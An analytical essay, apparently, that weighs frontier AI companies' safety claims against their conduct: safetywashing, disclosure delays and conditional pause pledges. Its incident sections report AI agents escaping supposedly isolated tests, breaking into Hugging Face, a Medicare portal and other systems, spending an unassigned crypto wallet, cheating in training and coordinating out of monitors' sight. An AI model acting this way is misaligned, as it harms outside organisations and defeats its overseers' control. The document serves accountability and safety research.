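In response to such concerns, the institute now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain and lets them decide how much credit the rules deserve. The summaries also show that the rules are only a limited excuse. When the institute collected its evidence, no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed the risks of the most advanced AI or set out how companies should assess them. Government guidance calls for strict prevention of any loss of control that could threaten human survival,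 but companies are not legally required to follow it.

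## Whether public statements show how developers behave

The 2020 survey and the AI Safety Index both rely mostly on what developers publish about themselves, which outsiders can rarely check. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released unusually detailed accounts of things that had gone wrong inside their companies, so readers can compare their public statements with their conduct.

### How much silence proves

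In the 2020 survey, the share of neglectful projects is 6% if only the dismissive ones count, 58% if the silent ones are added, and 75% if every project without dedicated safety work counts. Giving credit only for safety research or a safety team would raise the share to 89%.

The silent projects make the most difference to the total. Suppose that a share q of all projects are neglectful, that a share a of the neglectful ones are silent, and that a share b of the careful ones are silent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a silent project is neglectful is

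qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Nobody has measured how many projects are neglectful or how many of each kind are silent, so any figures are only an illustration. If half of all projects are neglectful, and 80% of neglectful projects and 30% of careful ones are silent, then out of 100 projects, 40 neglectful ones and 15 careful ones are silent. The probability that a silent project is neglectful is then 40/55, or 73%. Silence would be evidence of neglect, but anyone who called every silent project neglectful would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. If only 20% of all projects were neglectful and the rates of silence were the same, the probability would fall to 40%.

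The survey cannot show which figures are right. The first set implies that 55% of projects are silent, close to the 53% that Fitzgerald and colleagues found. But 53% would also be silent if 20% of projects were neglectful and 46% of the careful ones said nothing. In that case, a silent project would have only a 30% chance of being neglectful.

Careful developers have several innocent reasons to say nothing:

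- They have too few people to write about anything except the software.
- They think their system is so far from AGI that there is nothing to report.
- They published in a language other than English, or after Fitzgerald and colleagues had finished most of their searching in September 2020.
- They hide their methods from competitors, including the methods that make their systems safer.
- Their lawyers fear that a written record of dangers would help someone sue.
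- A government restricts what they say, as Reuters reported of DeepSeek.

Most of these reasons fit small projects better than large ones. A company with a press office and thousands of staff has little excuse for publishing nothing about safety, so its silence should count as much stronger evidence of neglect than a hobbyist's. If 70% of careful hobbyists were silent, with the other figures unchanged, silence would raise the probability of neglect only from 50% to 53%. If 5% of careful large companies were silent, it would raise the probability to 94%.

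Fitzgerald and colleagues read silence about profit the opposite way, suspecting that companies often had profit as a goal without saying so. This difference is reasonable, because a company usually gains by advertising its concern for safety but gains little by advertising its wish for money. But if talking about safety is good for business, a careless company has a reason to do it too. In the illustration with 73%, ten of the 45 projects that talk about safety are neglectful.

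### Safetywashing

Safetywashing, a word modelled on "greenwashing", means making a company, a product or a piece of research look safer than it is. A company can do this without lying, by reporting the tests its model passed and leaving out the dangers it never tested for. The Future of Life Institute raises this criticism in its index, where one reviewer thought companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly. The institute adds that companies can then promote their products as safer than others even when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

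The index concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" because reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The point about legislation is weaker, since a company that praises regulation and then opposes a bill may be insincere or may think the bill is a bad one.

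Policy and practice are easier to compare on whistleblowing. Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblower policies, and Meta and Google DeepMind have described theirs, or related arrangements, in other ways. The reviewers credited anonymous channels and some protection against retaliation, but found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies. They cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, an alleged firing at OpenAI, and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. Some of these disputes had nothing to do with AGI, but they still matter for it because an engineer who sees a colleague punished for a complaint will hesitate before making their own.

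Public commitments can also lapse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Working with an army does not make a company careless about AGI, but the reversals are a reason to check whether any promise is still in force.

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that they were committed to keeping AI under human control. Sam Altman said OpenAI made "significant efforts to ensure safety is built into our systems at all levels", and Dario Amodei said Anthropic aimed to lead by example. In August 2026, after models from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) referred back to this testimony.

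### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models were taking hacking tests in an environment that should have been isolated. Without being told to, they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. Security staff blocked the known route and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, which announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day, and by 21 July it had told Hugging Face and the public.

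The Center for AI Safety wrote in August that the agents had been communicating "unbeknownst to OpenAI". This was too generous to OpenAI, whose later account shows that one team had seen some of the communication. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Restarting the tests was partly an honest mistake, because apparently nobody who did it knew all the facts. But a company that measures how well its models hack should expect them to attack the systems that confine them during the test, and these models had already gained administrator access to an internal system. Stopping the tests for a few weeks to find out what else the agents had done would have been a very small burden compared with the possible harm, so restarting them looks negligent under the Hand formula. However, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that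 anyone understood the danger well enough to make the restart reckless.

OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. The company had been investing in ways to catch such behaviour, but these precautions failed. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. It was foreseeable that giving a persistent agent a task it might be unable to finish, with no safe way to give up, would cause trouble.

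OpenAI's response slowed its own work, which makes it better evidence of concern than a statement would be. It delayed training runs on its most advanced models, locked away the model mainly responsible, and paused those internal uses of its next model, Astra, that did not meet new security standards. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

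### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI was less open about other incidents. Outside researchers found that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed this because the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. A few days later, Fortune (2026) described new data showing that the agents had reached more websites than OpenAI had detailed, though the company had acknowledged there were others.

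The explanation about similarity is weak. A researcher who studies the behaviour may learn little from another example, but the people who run the wiki need to know what happened to their site.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. A month later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the total had reached 19. Most of the cases dated from May or June. The four most recently disclosed had all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

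In one of the four, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially refused it access. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it. Both models went ahead even though their written reasoning included doubts about whether they should. An automated grader, another AI model that scored the work, did not consistently flag the hospital-bed download as a problem.

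OpenAI replied that it had since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and had extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all training and testing, which implies that the monitoring had been incomplete. A company with OpenAI's resources can't easily blame bad luck for failing to watch agents that could reach the internet. But OpenAI acted carefully in looking for old incidents and publishing them, even though it began doing so under pressure.

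### The delay in telling Australia

The breach of an Australian health-data portal shows where the time went. Using documents released to the Australian parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
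| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI's failure in the first 54 days was mainly that it didn't detect the breach. It later found the breach by searching billions of old training and test runs, and it deserves some credit for looking, but it should have been watching at the time.

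The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI already knew. It may have needed time to establish what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning before finishing its investigation. In July, it had told Hugging Face within about a day of connecting its agents to that attack. This time, it sent its email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. That is a normal place to report a weakness noticed in someone else's system, but OpenAI's own agent had already used this weakness. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

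Australia's government was responsible for the last nine days. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". His complaint about the delay is fair for at least the 29 days, which are the best evidence in this case of too little regard for the people affected.

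### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. A week later the company announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One model had published malicious software that ended up on 15 real computers, and another had scanned about 9,000 targets.

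The cause of Anthropic's incidents was more ordinary than at OpenAI. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered roughly 141,000 records and missed some. While gathering material for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident, from January. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

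The configuration error looks like an honest mistake, but the failure to notice it is harder to excuse. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, and confirming that a sealed test is sealed should take little effort. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames "a failure of operational security" and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier publications, so it already knew that its models would sometimes cause harm to finish a task and had more reason to check that its tests were sealed.

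Anthropic disclosed the incidents well. It announced the first three within about a week of starting to look, and later admitted that its first search had been inadequate. But it started looking only because the attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed a rival. Without that attack, the public might still think Anthropic's tests were secure.

### Why a longer list of incidents can mean a more careful company

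It would be a mistake to rank developers by how many incidents they have published. The number is roughly

incidents that happened × share noticed × share disclosed.

The number of incidents a developer publishes depends on how many it notices and discloses, as well as how many occur. In a hypothetical case, one company has 25 incidents, notices 80% of them and discloses 90% of those, so it publishes 18. Another has 100 incidents, notices 20% and discloses 25% of those, so it publishes five. The second company has four times as many incidents but looks more than three times as safe. The problem is real, since Anthropic had nothing to report until it searched its records. Meta also found that its models had broken into companies. A developer that has announced no incidents may not have looked for them.

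American law does little to correct this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Disclosure is therefore largely voluntary, and a company that reports its failures risks looking worse than one that keeps quiet.

### What employees say about testing and safety culture

Employees can see much that a company does not publish. On 28 July more than a thousand people who worked at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the signatories acknowledge that competition makes it hard for any one company to hold back. This is evidence for the explanation behind the race models from people who feel the pressure themselves. But the letter concerns the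 whole industry and does not accuse any company of a particular lapse.

Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he did not concede that products had come first.

Complaints like Leike's may give a skewed picture of a company. People who resign tend to be the least satisfied, and they may know only their own part of the company. But those who stay depend on it for their income, and some former employees have signed agreements not to criticise it. A shortage of complaints is therefore weak evidence of good practice, just as a project's silence is weak evidence of neglect.

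Testing time is easier to check than a company's culture. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

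Both accounts could be true. Automation can repeat a known test in hours, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought of, and the extra months would matter for finding those. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up some of its chance of finding such dangers to release models sooner, which comes closer to a deliberate trade-off than anything in its account of the Hugging Face attack. But more time before release would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because they happened while the companies were still training or testing their models. To prevent them, the companies needed to supervise that work more closely.

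## Safety pledges that depend on what rivals do

AI companies also assume that some developers, usually their rivals, are careless. They use this assumption to help explain why they build a technology they call dangerous and, more recently, why they no longer promise to stop if the danger becomes too great.

### The argument for taking part

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described the thinking that led to Anthropic. It held that many groups can build powerful AI, so the danger depends heavily on how they build it, and that one careful company could make the whole industry safer.

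OpenAI used similar reasoning in its 2018 charter. It thought that advocating safety would not be enough on its own, so it also had to be at the cutting edge of AI. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead.

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not any particular company takes part.
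2. Without that company, less careful developers would be in the lead.
3. A company at the front can make the others more careful.
4. A careful company should therefore take part.

Whether AGI will be built regardless of a decision to stop depends on who makes that decision. If a single company withdrew, little would change, since followers usually catch up with a leader within about half a year. But the few companies that can build the most capable models could change a great deal by deciding together, and governments could change more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, but within a year the plan had failed because neither side would leave the race first. The computer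 scientist Yoshua Bengio recounts this as a warning in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The episode shows that a race can continue by choice and that the choice is hard to reverse.

Nearly every leading company can tell itself that the others would be worse. According to Bengio, each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy AI morally, and at most one of them can be right. Anthropic's claim has some outside support, since it has the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index, but its D+ on plans for controlling AGI is the same as OpenAI's. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to tell investors about a $30 trillion market. Even if the call was sincere, that position gives the company a strong motive to conclude that it is the careful one, so outsiders should want better evidence than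 its own opinion.

The evidence that a leader can make others more careful comes mostly from Anthropic. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic (2026) adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and that several governments have since begun to require such frameworks. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced the other companies, but they may have been responding to the same worries about AI.

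Amodei admits to "a real tension" between the influence a leading company has on its rivals and the way its lead speeds up the whole field. As an invented example, suppose the other developers would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful company only 10%, and that the careful company has a 30% chance of building AGI first. If it takes part, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, adding four percentage points to each developer's risk, the total rises to 21%, and the careful company has made things worse despite being the safest. If its example also cuts the others' risk by a quarter, the total drops to about 17%. The case for taking part therefore depends on the company's influence at least as much as on its own care.

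### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that other companies later imitated. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to stop if the safeguards were not ready, regardless of what its rivals did.

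| Version | Date | Main change affecting the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Made the commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept it, but replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model is far from the danger thresholds |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its current security standard must stop |
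| 3.0 | February 2026 | Made the promise to delay depend on competitors |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors |

Before 2026, Anthropic loosened the policy without mentioning rivals. It narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect, which looks convenient. But it gave a specific reason, which was that few employees could steal a model and the misuse it feared required many people to have access.

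Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay development in only two situations, and only for models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

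- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

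No promise to delay applies when the race is close and one rival is careless, the situation in which race models predict the most danger. This situation also best fits 2026, when the top companies are close together and none is credited with an explicit strategy for controlling AGI. Uncertainty weakens the promises further, because both require clear or strong evidence before they apply, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

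Version 3.0 also added a useful requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review it. Anthropic still plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other developers do. Its newer safety goals are less binding, since it describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments".

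Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not establish that they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after stronger models had arrived. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. On this point Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

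The highest standards are hard to meet, which is a good reason not to promise them. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, because a company can stop without anyone's help. Under the old policy, if nobody could meet a standard, there would have been no model. To justify the change, Anthropic also has to argue that stopping alone would make the world less safe.

### Similar changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

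OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from promises to pause even if rivals do not, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its reviewers found that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". OpenAI added that clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The same reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own pause commitments.

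A company that keeps its safety requirements but reserves the right to adjust them must still decide to do so, and outsiders may notice when it does, whereas a company that drops a commitment can no longer be caught breaking it. The institute's reviewers nevertheless saw a pattern common to these retreats: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". They warned that this encourages a race to the bottom. Axios concluded from the report that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

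### The case against pausing alone

In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Both claims are plausible for a long pause, since a company that stopped for two years would end up with little influence and little revenue to pay its researchers.

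The argument is overstated for a short pause. The lead would pass to the runner-up, which may not be the least careful developer. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would probably move ahead. Anthropic may believe that it is more careful than either, but the difference is much smaller than the one between Anthropic and a company with no safety framework. A company can also survive a brief slowdown. OpenAI slowed down after the attack on Hugging Face without waiting for its rivals, and one of its models still ranked second in November.

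A public promise to pause can also make rivals more careful, as it does in the race model. Competitor clauses weaken that effect, because a rival that reads one learns that it can cancel the other company's restraint by not holding back itself.

### Support for a pause, with conditions

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, the conditions were that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge.

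Statements with so many conditions are weak evidence that the companies are willing to stop, but a government that wanted to negotiate a pause could quote the statements back to them.

The tone changed in September, after the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. On the 11th, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). By the 15th, Altman was promising to slow down without waiting for Congress, though he added that this did not mean stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (2026).

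Amodei's plan combines a step that Anthropic took alone with limits that depend on agreement with others. Anthropic committed immediately to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's who check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI said it would match this. Limits on the speed of progress would come later, first through agreement among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. Some of that coordination could break competition law, so Amodei wants an exemption. The commitment to evaluators is valuable, but it does not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

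In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He could still want the option of a pause, but his statement suggests that he does not expect to use it soon.

Huamani and Chan note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. It is hard to tell whether any has done so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and replaced it with GPT-6.2 by November, but nobody outside the company knows how fast it would have moved otherwise.

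### Whether the expectation of carelessness fulfils itself

Suppose that four companies would each like to keep a pledge to pause, but only if they are at least 80% sure that the other three will keep theirs. Each believes that any one rival is 90% likely to do so. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all three will is 0.9³, or 73%. That is below 80%, so all four companies abandon their pledges, even though they would have preferred to keep them and each thought any one rival was likely to do the same. Their withdrawals then seem to confirm the doubts that caused them.

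A self-fulfilling expectation of carelessness looks the same from the outside as a correct forecast. It is self-fulfilling only if the rivals would have kept their pledges had this company kept its own. A secret military programme would probably ignore Anthropic's policy, so expecting it to be careless does not make it careless. But the leading companies watch one another. If they copy good practices, as Amodei says they do, they can also copy a retreat, and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

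The dates only partly fit this explanation. OpenAI's competitor clause came first, so Anthropic cannot have caused it. But in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It changed its pledge because it expected other companies to behave badly, though this was probably one cause among several, since its doubts about thresholds and politics might have led it to rewrite the policy anyway.

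Conditional promises can also support restraint. In the models of repeated races, developers who start safe and then copy their rivals can keep an entire field safe. Much depends on what a company does when it is unsure how careful its rivals are. Anthropic promises to delay if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. A promise to delay unless it has strong evidence that a rival is careless would depend on rivals just as much, but would commit the company to delay when it is unsure.

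### Bengio's call for staff to leave

Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, thinks safety-minded people should stop helping these companies compete. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He writes that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they can conflict with preparing the next model for release. He doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time, and he thinks no company is prepared to build AI safely, nor is the United States or China.

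Bengio had complained in September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race". The letter asks individuals not to use that excuse themselves. It quotes Coxon on colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and try only to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio admits to a similar failing, saying that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

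He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. The argument for taking part also applies to individuals, because if everyone who cares about safety leaves, the people who remain will be less careful. Amodei makes this argument most fully in his November essay, where he says that responsible people can make AI much safer by building it. He and Bengio also disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Bengio writes that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, while Amodei thinks that good choices can make the risk very small but never zero. Taken literally, Bengio's standard would rule out almost any powerful technology, including perhaps the safer AI he wants to build.

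But some of Amodei's own evidence supports Bengio. If companies become more careful when recruits choose employers for their safety practices, they should also notice when staff leave over safety. The chief executives made their statements in September, within days of Coxon's resignation. The resignation cannot fully explain them, because the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI in AI research had also alarmed Amodei. But it seems to have had more effect than most internal memos do.

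Researchers who leave an AI company do not necessarily lose access to it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he is joining METR, which assesses AI companies from outside, because competition pushes all of them to spend too little on safety. Researchers can also go to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that does not scheme and respects human safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

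The people with the most power to slow the companies have mostly stayed in their jobs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed July's open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate a slowdown voluntarily, before the government became involved. That seems a fair test of those who stay, because their argument for staying depends on using their position.

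### What verification would have to show

A conditional pledge can bind a company only if somebody can tell whether the condition holds. This requires knowing what rivals are training as well as what they have released, and whether their safeguards work. In the example with four companies, suppose inspections raised each company's confidence that any given rival would comply from 90% to 95%. Each company would then put the chance that all three rivals would comply at 86% instead of 73%, and all four would keep their pledges.

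The companies would also need a common measure of progress. In November Pachocki proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing used for Anthropic's models have typically been too high, so outsiders cannot easily work out a company's pace.

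Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power. Independent evaluators inside Anthropic would monitor these figures. The figures would be more useful for a pledge if every leading company reported them in the same way.

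Inspectors will also see things that they cannot publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the inspectors could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry in a race, and Shulman's idea of inspectors who report only violations would address it. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival would have to trust METR's judgment before risking its own position on it.

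Someone other than the company should also decide when a pledge's condition no longer holds. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, and a company under pressure may conclude this too soon. The company could instead agree to show its evidence to independent evaluators and wait for their answer before relaxing any commitment.

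Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can reveal nothing about Moonshot or Z.ai. If nine companies had to trust one another, each would need to be just over 97% confident in each rival to be 80% confident in all eight. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could warn each side of the other's accidents, but neither could use it to check how fast the other was developing AI.
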